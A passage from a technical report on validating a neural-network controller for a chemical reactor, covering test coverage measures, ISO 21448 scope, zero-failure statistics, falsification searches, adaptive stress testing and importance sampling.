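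The 432 combinations include only one fault at a time, and each fault strikes a plant that is running steadily. With two different faults in a given order, there are $6 \times 5 = 30$ sequences. If the second fault can follow after any of ten delays, and the plant can start in any of the 72 combinations of the other four attributes, the total is

$$30 \times 10 \times 72 = 21{,}600$$

Covering order alone would take few tests. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* gives an example with six events, which can occur in 720 orders. Two tests include every order of any two events, because the second test reverses the first, and ten tests include every order of any three. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker extend the idea from events to combinations of settings in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*. They prove that running one covering array after another includes every ordered pair of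 combinations. For the reactor, two passes through the 24 tests would include all $125 \times 125 = 15{,}625$ ordered pairs in 48 tests, if nobody resets the plant in between.

The shortcut works for software because software usually keeps its state until the next command. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, a program fails only when it tries to write to a file whose position marker is already at the end. The marker stays there whether the next command arrives after a second or a week. But a tank keeps heating or cooling between events, so the same two faults in the same order can have quite different results depending on how much time separates them.

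For example, suppose the coolant fails for three minutes, which heats the tank from 80 to about 89 °C, and the network's temperature sensor sticks at some point.

| When the sensor sticks | What the network reads | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| As the coolant fails | 80 °C | The network does not ask for more cooling, and the tank may stay too hot after the coolant returns |
| As the coolant returns | 89 °C | The network keeps cooling at full strength, the tank gets too cold and unreacted material builds up |
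| An hour later | 80 °C | Nothing, until the next disturbance |

If a test plan recorded only the faults and their order, these three cases would count as one. The choice of ten delays is also arbitrary. One delay for every 30 seconds over four hours would give 480 delays and about a million cases. Adding a third fault, again with ten possible delays, would multiply the original total by 40, to 864,000.

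Whether this matters depends on the simulator's speed. If a model of the single tank runs 1,000 times faster than reality, a five-hour case takes 18 seconds and one computer can finish all 21,600 in four and a half days. With a detailed model of a whole plant that runs ten times faster than reality, the same number of cases would take 450 days. Engineers can use more computers, but they will also want to test many delays in the first few minutes and fewer over the following hours.

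Some of the cases will never happen as planned. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, deal with this problem in driving simulators that generate traffic with AI. They separate the conditions a tester requested from those that occurred, and then keep only the valid ones by removing duplicates and simulator errors. If $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ is the set of requested conditions and $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ the set with valid evidence, coverage is

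$$C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

In their main experiment, the simulator fully produced what the tester had asked for in 304 of 360 attempts.

Reactor tests need the same check. If the coolant stays off permanently instead of returning after three minutes, the shutdown system stops the reactor within about seven minutes, even at the lowest heat load. If four of the ten delays are ten minutes or longer, the second fault occurs after the reactor has already shut down. That removes $5 \times 4 \times 72 = 1{,}440$ cases, or 7% of the plan, although the test software may well report them as passed.

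### Measures suited to dynamics

Engineers can measure coverage by the states the plant reaches under the delays, rather than by counting the delays. The SUNRISE review describes two measures of this kind, the share of predefined states that the tests reach and the share of regions that a robot visits.

For the reactor, engineers could divide the tank temperature into five bands, the jacket temperature into five and the amount of unreacted material into four, which gives 100 regions. The reactor might enter two or three of them in normal operation. In a simulator, engineers can see which region the reactor is in at every moment, because the simulator calculates the amount of unreacted material, which the real plant does not measure.

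This suits a continuous process because the plant's present state contains whatever matters about its past. If two tests bring the tank to exactly the same state, with the same outside conditions and the same values in the controller's memory, they will continue in the same way. Many of the 21,600 cases may therefore be near-duplicates, while a few may reach regions that no other case does.

Engineers have to choose the right variables to define the regions. Ten variables with five bands each would give almost ten million regions, so engineers have to leave most variables out, and tests that differ only in an omitted variable count as covering the same region. For example, a tank at 90 °C is in more danger if its temperature is rising than if it is falling, which is a reason to include the rate of change. Many regions are also physically impossible, and coverage can't reach 100% unless engineers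 remove them from the total.

They also need to know how close each test came to failing. On the road, a common measure is time to collision. In the reactor, a similar measure is the time left before the tank reaches the shutdown limit of 95 °C, which is two minutes for a tank at 89 °C that warms by 3 degrees a minute.

A more general approach is to write the requirement as a formula over time and calculate the distance to violating it. The loss-of-cooling test required the tank to stay between 75 and 95 °C and to be back between 78 and 82 °C within half an hour. For a two-hour test with $T(t)$ as the tank temperature after $t$ minutes, engineers would write

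$$\Box_{[0,120]}\,(75 < T < 95) \;\wedge\; \Box_{[30,120]}\,(78 < T < 82)$$

where $\Box$ means "at all times in this interval" and $\wedge$ means "and". The distance, usually called robustness, is the smallest margin to any of the limits while that limit applies:

$$\rho = \min\Bigl\{ \min_{0 \le t \le 120} \bigl(95 - T,\; T - 75\bigr),\; \min_{30 \le t \le 120} \bigl(82 - T,\; T - 78\bigr) \Bigr\}$$

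Suppose the tank peaks at 89 °C, dips to 76 °C when the coolant returns, and stays between 79.2 and 80.5 °C after half an hour. The margins are 6, 1, 1.5 and 1.2 degrees, so $\rho = 1$. The test passed by only 1 degree, and the main risk was too much cooling. A negative $\rho$ would mean a violation.

Robustness makes a coverage measure more useful, although it does not measure coverage itself. If engineers record the smallest $\rho$ in each region, they can see which regions the tests reached and how narrow the margins were there. Search methods can also use robustness to steer simulations towards failure. If a requirement combines temperatures and concentrations, engineers need to scale them first, because a margin of one degree is not comparable to a margin of 1 mol/L.

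### Coverage and risk

The main criticism of all these measures is that high coverage of a poorly chosen list is weak evidence about risk. Suppose the network passes all 21,600 cases. Its coverage is 100%, but every test may have run with a clean jacket wall, because none of the five attributes describes deposits there.

Adding the wall as a sixth attribute with three values would raise the number of single-fault combinations from 432 to 1,296. Testing every pair of values might still miss a cooling shortfall that depends on four conditions at once. In the earlier calculation for the ODD, the cooling fell clearly short when the feed was both fast and rich, the wall was coated and the water was warmer than 14 °C. A test set that includes every four-way combination needs at least $6 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 216$ tests.

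Measuring coverage against a list made for another purpose is a particular risk. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a model to label driving data with 95 types of conflict taken from a study of human drivers, but software may fail in ways that people do not. A plant owner who measures coverage against a HAZOP written for a conventional controller would have the same problem.

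*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests that the proportion of untested combinations can help estimate the remaining risk. This proportion is a useful warning sign, but even with a good list of combinations, it is not the same as the proportion of risk. The plant could spend half of its operating time in the untested tenth of the list, or only a few minutes a year.

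The usual reply is to weight the scenarios on the list. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) estimate risk by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and the crash's consequences, then adding up the products over the whole ODD. The probability of a crash is unknown for untested scenarios, but engineers can still weight them by exposure and severity. The table does this for four invented cases.

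| Case | Events a year | Relative harm if mishandled | Weight | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in feed | 100 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| Fast feed on a hot day | 10 | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Three-minute loss of cooling | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Loss of cooling with much unreacted material in the tank | 0.01 | 25,000 | 250 | No |

Plain coverage is 75%. Weighted coverage is $250/500 = 50\%$, which gives a better idea of what is missing. But if the last case happens once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, its weight is 25 and weighted coverage rises to 91%. Plant owners rarely have enough data to tell those two frequencies apart, so they should report the range of weighted coverage.

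Experimental evidence gives weighting some support, but less than the headline figures suggest. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ranked 1,000 images from a car's camera by severity, exposure, how hard the hazard is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Among the 200 highest-ranked images, 98.5% showed a pedestrian that the detector had missed in a high-risk condition, against 34% of 200 random images. But only 366 of the 1,000 images showed a high-risk condition, so a random selection was unlikely to score much above 37%. The detector was also poor, missing about 95% of the pedestrians in the random set.

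The same experiment also shows that weighting cannot supply records that do not exist, a limit that matters more for plants. Night scenes had one of the highest weights but made up only 0.2% of the images, and the weighted selection could raise their share to at most 1%. Hüger's remedy is to report which conditions have too little evidence alongside the results, which any plant owner could do.

A simulator can fill some of those gaps. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts with a covering array, includes the upper and lower limits of each continuous factor, and then adds tests where the risk is highest. For the reactor, that would mean running the 24 tests for pairs, adding tests at the edges of the ODD, and putting most of the remaining effort into faults that occur while the tank is already hot or full of unreacted material. Any condition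 left off the list would still have a weight of zero.

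## Does the ISO 21448 treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios hold for a plant?

Carmakers use ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to evaluate the risk from dangerous scenarios they have not identified. A plant owner can apply the standard's reasoning almost unchanged, but will find it much harder to gather comparable evidence, which for cars is usually a very large number of miles driven.

### The four areas

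The standard divides scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The areas for the example reactor might look like this.

| | The controller copes | The controller behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | A small rise in feed flow | Loss of cooling with much unreacted material in the tank |
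| Developers do not know it | Countless harmless combinations of feed, weather and equipment | No example is possible, because writing it down would make it known |

Developers change the system's design or restrict its use until the known dangerous scenarios carry an acceptable risk. They also search for unknown ones and treat any they find the same way. No search can prove that none are left, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is small.

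The 2021 draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown ones Area 3. The published edition (ISO, 2022) drops those labels from the clause titles; clause 10 covers known scenarios and clause 11 unknown ones. Under clause 10, engineers check the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuation separately, then the integrated system. The methods recommended for clause 11 include searching real traffic for new scenarios and long-term fleet testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). After release, the manufacturer has to check its estimate of the residual risk against experience in service.

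Developers also need an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre, which they turn into a validation target that can be tested, such as a number of hours without dangerous behaviour. In a worked example from the standard, an emergency braking system may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. For a plant, the corresponding limit is the demand rate assumed for its shutdown system.

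The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO has begun to revise it. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the start date as 14 October 2025. The revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The listed scope has not changed, so the next edition will probably still cover only road vehicles.

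### A chain in which nothing breaks

When a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the system behaves dangerously, but people get hurt only if the surroundings expose them to harm from that behaviour and nobody regains control in time. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway. Whether anyone is hurt depends largely on whether another car is close behind.

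ISO adds that a trigger can consist of several conditions that "gradually happen", which matters more for a reactor than for most road scenarios. Suppose that over six weeks an upstream unit lets through increasing amounts of an impurity that sticks to the reactor's catalyst and slows the reaction. The feed still arrives at 10 m³/h and 2.0 mol/L, so the reactor stays within every limit in its ODD. The reaction releases less heat, so the network reduces the cooling to keep the tank at 80 °C.

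The simulator used to train the network did not include this impurity. In training, a tank that needed little cooling always had a lean feed and contained little unreacted material. The network therefore learned to reopen the coolant valve slowly in that state, to avoid overcooling the tank. Now the operators raise the setpoint from 80 to 82 °C, an ordinary change, and the higher temperature drives the impurity off the catalyst. The reaction returns to full speed within minutes.

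Suppose the tank holds 5 m³ and normally converts 95% of the reactant, leaving 0.1 mol/L unreacted. With the impurity, it converts only 75%, leaving 0.5 mol/L, which is 2,000 mol more than usual in the whole tank. At 95 kJ per mole, the extra reactant can release 190,000 kJ. Warming the tank by one degree takes 10,000 kJ, so without more cooling it could warm by 19 degrees to 101 °C, above the shutdown limit of 95 °C.

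| Link in the chain | Emergency braking | Example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The software can mistake a sign for a car | The network treats a low need for cooling as a sign of lean feed |
| Triggering condition | A view of the sign that causes the mistake | Six weeks of impure feed, then a higher setpoint |
| Hazardous behaviour | Hard braking on a clear road | The coolant valve opens too slowly |
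| What makes it matter | A car close behind | 2,000 mol of extra unreacted material |
| Loss of control | The driver behind cannot stop in time | The shutdown system and relief device fail to contain the reaction |

During the six weeks, product analysis would show that less of the reactant was being converted, but staff might attribute this to an ageing catalyst.

The old PID loops would also have let the material build up. But they open the valve as soon as the temperature rises, whatever the cause, and might have kept the peak just below 95 °C. Earlier episodes could then have passed without a trip, and an engineer searching the records for dangerous events would have skipped them. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, by Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, describes the same problem in driving. The paper calls it a misconception that developers need to test only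 critical situations, because a situation that is routine for one system can become critical for another.

### What process-safety researchers call un-postulated events

Process engineers have a similar concept. *Path-Sampling and Dynamic Risk Assessment for Rare Abnormal Events* (Seider, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses "un-postulated" for rare events that nobody considered when designing the plant. Such events often trigger catastrophic accidents, according to *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (Sudarshan and Seider, 2024). It cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, whose root cause the HAZOP studies had not identified. Alarms based on a HAZOP often miss such events, and too few are recorded to estimate how likely they are.

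Un-postulated events are a broader category than the unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448. They can include equipment failures, which ISO 21448 leaves to another standard, and events that reduce production or quality without hurting anyone.

More importantly, an un-postulated event is one that the plant's designers did not foresee, whereas an unknown hazardous scenario also depends on how a particular controller responds. Replacing the controller can create new ones even if nothing else in the plant changes. The impurity might have been only a nuisance for 20 years under the old loops. An owner who installs a learned controller therefore can't assume that the old hazard study is still complete, however good it was.

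This kind of danger can arise without a learned controller. Seider and colleagues simulated a stirred tank with a heat-releasing reaction, a simple proportional controller and a randomly varying feed concentration. On rare occasions, the variations moved the tank from a state in which most of the feed reacts to one in which little does. They found these transitions with a simulation method that concentrates on rare events.

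Developers of automated vehicles run similar searches. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one that uses genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Such a search can turn unknown scenarios into known ones, but it can vary only what someone has put into the simulator. If the reactor model does not include impurities, the search cannot find the chain above.

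### Which side of the scope a learned controller falls on

ISO 21448 covers only series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not formally apply to plants. It is more useful to ask whether the reasons for its scope would justify including a learned process controller if plants were eligible.

The separation of insufficiencies from faults fits a plant well. ISO 26262, the companion standard on faulty hardware and software, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. It therefore doesn't cover an intended function that is itself unsafe, and the failure data used in process safety have much the same gap. ISO accepts that an insufficiency could be regarded as a systematic fault, but holds that it needs its own measures.

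The standard also excludes hazards such as fire, toxicity, reactivity and the release of energy, unless the intended function directly causes them. These hazards include most of what can go wrong in a chemical plant. The standard would therefore cover a runaway reaction that starts because the network chose too little cooling, but not a leak from a corroded pipe.

The hardest condition for a plant to meet is situational awareness. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a proper understanding of the situation, and where the system derives that understanding from complex sensors and processing algorithms. A reactor's network has to act correctly in situations that its sensors do not show, including deposits on the wall and unreacted material in the tank. It does this through a processing algorithm that nobody can check by reading. An engineer could reasonably argue that the standard does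 not apply, because a reactor's thermometers and flow meter are simple compared with a car's cameras and radar. But simple sensors make the network's task harder, because a few temperatures fit many different states of the tank.

ISO 21448 also excludes existing functions with well-established and well-trusted methods of validation, such as airbags and stability control. PID loops belong in this group because engineers have tuned and tested them for generations. The 2021 draft included an example of how a function can lose the exemption. If a carmaker replaced an airbag's simple accelerometer trigger with complex sensing of the road and cabin, the standard could become relevant again. The published scope omits this example, but the same reasoning applies when a network replaces a PID loop. The task and the valve stay the same, but engineers' trust in the old rule does not transfer to the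 new one.

On balance, the example network falls within the scope, and the loops it replaced do not. A learned controller with only one or two inputs and no memory would be closer to the loops, because engineers can plot its output for every input value. They would still have to test how the plant responds.

The approach has started to spread beyond road vehicles. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* is a committee draft for machines such as excavators. According to its summary, the draft does not require complex sensors, which would suit a plant, but it excludes machines that keep learning after development. A plant standard would probably need the same exclusion, because engineers' tests would not cover a controller that has since retrained itself.

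Complying with ISO 21448 would not prove that a controller is safe. Op den Camp and colleagues call it a common misconception that following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 fully covers the safety of an automated vehicle.

### What a run without failures can prove

Because nobody can list the unknown scenarios, developers rely partly on operating experience. If a system runs for long enough without a dangerous failure, dangerous scenarios, known or unknown, must be rare, but the time this takes makes it difficult to do.

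Suppose dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A high rate makes a clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for the rate:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

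After $T$ hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/T$. This means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The same formula works for miles.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far must cars drive without a death to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles? | 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 | About 275 million miles |
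| How long must a controller run to show a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour? | 3 ÷ 0.00001 | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
| What does a clean 35-day trial show? | 3 ÷ 840 hours | Fewer than about 31 failures a year |

The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The rate of 1.09 was the rate for American traffic in 2013. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The hourly limit in the next row is the lowest rate that British guidance lets a plant claim for an ordinary control system. The 35 days is the length of one trial of a learned controller in a real plant.

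The controller in the last row might never fail, but the trial alone could not distinguish it from one that causes a dangerous upset 31 times a year, which no plant would accept.

These figures are also the best case, because they assume no failures. If the engineers decide beforehand to allow one failure, the 34 years become about 54. They may not extend a failed test, because this gives a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues point out that, under the usual rules, a failure means starting a new test. Estimating a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock's cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. A controller that fails once in ten years would need about 960 years to produce as many failures.

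A lower confidence level shortens the test. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's example uses 67%. This replaces the 3 in the formula with about 1.1 and cuts the 34 years to about 13, but a controller exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three.

When the argument is applied to a plant, its weakest part is probably the assumption of a constant failure rate. A 35-day trial in spring includes no hot summer cooling water, hardly any catalyst ageing and perhaps no deposits. It might also fall entirely between two episodes of impure feed. The bound of 31 failures a year therefore holds only for conditions like those in the trial, not for the whole year.

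### Why pooled hours help a fleet more

A car company can shorten the wait by running many cars at once. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but distance alone is not enough to pass their test. The test also requires no deaths and one unchanged system, and Waymo will have used many versions of its software over those miles.

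A fleet can show more about frequent events than about rare ones. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet that drove about 4 million miles without an injury could show that its injury rate was below the human rate.

Plants could pool their hours too, but the pooled result would limit only the average rate of dangerous failures across the plants. Suppose 100 different plants each run their own learned controller for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without a dangerous failure. Together they have the 300,000 hours that a single plant would take 34 years to collect. That result is consistent with 99 perfect controllers and one that fails 0.001 times an hour, or nearly nine times a year. The owner of any one plant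 could therefore judge its controller only from that plant's own 3,000 hours.

For cars the average is much more useful, because every car in a fleet can run the same software and the public cares about the fleet's total. Pooling is imperfect even for cars. Op den Camp and colleagues compared cut-ins on Dutch and German motorways and found that the most common time gap was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany. They had only 161 German examples, so the difference may be chance, but a developer would still have to check before counting Dutch miles as evidence for Germany. Chemical plants differ from one another far more than this, and even their trained networks are different.

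Engineers could instead weight other plants' hours less, as in the earlier estimate of coolant failures. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for doing this with data from earlier vehicles, and they warn that even a small change to a system can alter its behaviour enough to make the old data unrepresentative. Retraining a network on the same reactor raises the same problem, so a plant that retrains every year may never have more than a year of hours to count. Packaged boilers are again the exception, if the supplier installs the same unchanged controller on all of them.

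### Getting more out of fewer hours

Carmakers also find the required distances impractical. Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing needed to estimate residual risk. They concluded that none could fully replace road testing, and that none was both widely accepted and fully worked out. For scenario-based testing, one of the ten, they found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough. They acknowledge that their ratings of the methods are subjective.

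One of the more promising ideas is to split a rare failure into a trigger and a response:

$$\text{upsets a year} = \text{triggers a year} \times P(\text{upset} \mid \text{trigger})$$

Suppose an owner wants to show with 95% confidence that rich feed causes fewer than 0.1 dangerous upsets a year. Operating data alone would require 30 years without such an upset. The plant's records contain ten episodes of rich feed in ten years, so the true frequency is below about 1.84 a year with 97.5% confidence. To meet the target, the network must mishandle at most $0.1 / 1.84 = 5.4\%$ of the episodes. A run of 66 realistic simulated episodes without a failure would show that, again with 97.5% confidence. The two chances of error add up to 5%, so the whole argument has at least 95% confidence.

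The method cuts 30 years to 66 simulations, provided that the simulator is accurate and the episodes are representative. But it works only because someone has already identified rich feed as a trigger. The same calculation for the impurity would need a count of episodes that nobody knew to look for. The method therefore belongs with the known scenarios of clause 10.

Extreme value analysis does not require a list of triggers. Engineers record how close the system comes to an accident, fit a statistical distribution to the closest calls, and extrapolate to estimate how often accidents would occur. Betschinske and colleagues report that such studies of ordinary driving data estimated collision rates in line with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a zero-failure test would need. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

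For the reactor, engineers could record the highest tank temperature in each week and extrapolate to 95 °C. This would take little extra work, because the historian already stores the temperature, and the estimate would include ordinary disturbances that nobody had identified. But the extrapolation is valid only if the rare peaks come from the same process as the common ones. During six weeks of impure feed the tank stays at 80 °C, so those weeks would appear to be among the safest in the record.

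## Can simulation find and count rare failures of a process controller?

Extreme value analysis extrapolates from weeks in which nothing went wrong. With a simulator, engineers can simulate as many bad weeks as computer time allows. They can use it to find failures (sequences of disturbances that take the tank to its shutdown limit) or to estimate how many times a year failures would occur.

In another proposition attached to his thesis, De Gelder wrote that searching for scenarios in which a driving system fails is a common and intuitive way to assess it, but not an effective way to prove it safe. Finding a failure shows only that the failure rate is above zero, and finding none may just mean that the search was poor. The reactor's owner has to compare the network with an assumed rate of 0.1 demands a year on the shutdown system, and even a long list of failures doesn't show how often they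 would occur.

Searching still comes first in practice, because engineers can't fix a kind of failure they have never seen.

### Searching for a violation

Engineers call this search falsification. It starts from a requirement about behaviour over time, such as the two-hour temperature limits in the loss-of-cooling test, and tries to make the robustness $\rho$, the smallest margin to any limit, negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual formulation: find a starting state $x_0$ and a permitted input signal $u$ for which the simulated behaviour $\mathcal{M}(x_0, u)$ violates the requirement. Engineers commonly turn this into a minimisation:

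$$\min_{x_0,\,u} \; \rho\bigl(\mathcal{M}(x_0, u)\bigr)$$

For the reactor, $u$ would be the feed flow, feed concentration and cooling-water temperature over the two hours, all within the ODD. The program picks a signal, simulates it, calculates $\rho$ and alters the signal to reduce $\rho$. It stops when $\rho$ falls below zero or the computer time runs out. It does not require access to the inside of the network.

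Older methods fix the whole signal before each simulation. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second learner to choose the next input at every step, after it has observed the system's response to the last one. Its reward at each step is

$$e^{-\rho} - 1$$

where $\rho$ is now the margin at that moment. A margin of 2 earns −0.86, a margin of zero earns nothing, and a violation by 1 earns 1.72, so the learner gains by pushing the system towards its limits.

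They tested this on a simulated automatic car transmission with nine requirements, making 20 attempts at each with up to 200 simulations per attempt. One requirement was that the car's speed stay below a limit. One of their two learners found a violation in every attempt, after a median of 63 simulations. Two older methods, simulated annealing and cross-entropy, found none in 4,000 simulations each, even though violations existed. But on a requirement about how long the car stays in first gear, cross-entropy succeeded in 85% of attempts and the same learner in only 10%. Engineers who used a single method and found no failures could not have known whether that method suited the requirement, which is good evidence for de Gelder's proposition.

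*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) also addresses the problem that a search gives no guarantee when its allotted simulations run out. The method divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of $\rho$ in each, and estimates what share of the space leads to a violation. This share is closer to a count of failures, but it is not the rate at which they occur in operation. If 2% of the permitted combinations of feed and water temperature lead to a violation, the plant might spend half the summer at those combinations or never reach them.

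Two papers from 2026 propose new ways to search for inputs that break the requirement. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* fits a surrogate model to the system and applies optimal control to that model. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses language models to search, though its running example is again a car's automatic transmission.

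Plant equipment appears less often. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) tests a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The search began with a constant steam flow that left a margin of 0.206 and ended with a varying flow that left a margin of 0.0003, practically at the limit.

The most direct recent example is *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which stress-tests learned controllers on a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark. For papermaking, it varies noise, delay and drift. For Tennessee Eastman, it uses the benchmark's built-in disturbances, along with noise and sticking valves, over 48 simulated hours. The search looks for the boundary between conditions a controller can and can't handle, starting from 50 points with a budget of 200. This boundary would be very useful for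 writing an operational design domain (ODD), but engineers would also need to know how often the plant crosses it to calculate a failure rate.

### Rewarding likely disturbances

A search guided only by the margin does not favor plausible disturbances. If the permitted signals include an hour without coolant, the search will find that case, which every controller fails. Training a controller against an opponent has a similar problem. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that an unregulated opponent can produce disturbances so large that they dominate the training.

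Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the road version: an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that nobody could have avoided. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure. A second learner plays the part of the environment. At each time step it observes the state $s$ of the simulator and chooses a disturbance $x$, and the simulator then moves the plant and its controller forward. The learner's reward is

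$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant that is zero or positive, $d$ measures how far the run was from failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of that disturbance in that state. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is large enough, the learner first learns to cause a failure at all, and then to cause it with the least surprising disturbances.

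For the example reactor, the settings might be as follows.

| Part of the method | Setting for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Failure | The tank reaches 95 °C |
| Disturbances, chosen every minute | Changes in feed flow, feed concentration and cooling-water temperature |
| $p(x \mid s)$ | Fitted to the plant's records |
| $d$ | A large multiple of the gap between 95 °C and the highest temperature reached |
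| Length of a run | Five hours |

If a disturbance follows a normal distribution, the learner's penalty for each minute at $z$ standard deviations is $z^2/2$ more than for a minute with no deviation. A feed that is one standard deviation too rich for 30 minutes adds a total penalty of 15, while a spike of five standard deviations for three minutes adds 37.5. If both trip the reactor, the learner should settle on the smaller, longer deviation, which is $e^{22.5}$, or about six billion, times as likely. A search guided only by the margin could easily stop at the spike.

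This calculation assumes, as Lee and colleagues do, that each minute's disturbance is independent of the last. That assumption fits a plant badly. Feed that is rich now will almost certainly be rich a minute from now, because it comes from the same upstream tank. The method would treat 30 rich minutes in a row as 30 independent events and so rank the most realistic upset far too low. Engineers can correct this by also simulating the upstream tank and including its contents in the state $s$.

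Lee and colleagues also built a version for simulators whose state is hidden. The learner chooses only the seed of the random number generator, and the simulator reports the likelihood, the distance from failure and whether a failure occurred. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to any earlier moment. They needed this version because they were testing aircraft collision-avoidance software they had received as a compiled program. A plant owner with a vendor's closed simulator would have much the same problem.

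Another extension, differential stress testing, may be the most useful for plants. It runs the old and new systems in parallel and rewards the search for finding failures of the new system that the old one avoids. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a prototype collision-avoidance system with its predecessor. For the reactor, the old system would be the PID loops, and the search would target upsets that occur under the learned controller but not under those loops.

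However, the method does not consider how severe a failure is. Once a run has failed, the method tries only to make that run more likely, so it treats a tank that passes 95 °C while warming by 6 degrees a minute the same as one warming by 40. In the earlier example, the shutdown system could contain only the slower rise. Engineers could therefore run a second search that defines failure as passing 95 °C while warming by more than 30 degrees a minute.

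Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe how to apply adaptive stress testing to a neural network that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, with a sideways push as the disturbance. They also point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other. This bound applies to each failure sequence separately, not to their total. If the most likely sequence has a chance of one in a billion and a million others are almost as likely, the overall chance of failure is nearly one in a thousand. The method can therefore find failures, but it does not estimate their total probability. Koren and colleagues add that it needs accurate models of everything in the scenario and can get stuck on a failure that is only locally the most likely.

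### Counting with weighted samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate the plant many times under realistic disturbances and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This takes far more runs than a performance test does. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, for example, measures the average batch time of its learned controllers from 50 random starting conditions. That may be enough for an average, but a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of completing all 50 without a failure.

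Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a run's disturbances, $q(x)$ is the probability in the simulator, and $F(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose very rich feed arrives on one day in 1,000, and engineers include it in half of their simulated days. Each trip on a rich day then gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 500 of 1,000 simulated days have rich feed and 20 of those end in a trip, the estimate is $20 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.00004$ trips a day, or one in about 68 years. If engineers simulated rich feed only as often as it occurs, they would need 25,000 simulated days per trip, on average.

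The correction also increases the weight of runs from ordinary days. A trip on one of the 500 ordinary days would have a weight of about 2, and that single run would raise the estimate fiftyfold. The reliability of the estimate therefore depends on how well the engineers guess where the danger is.

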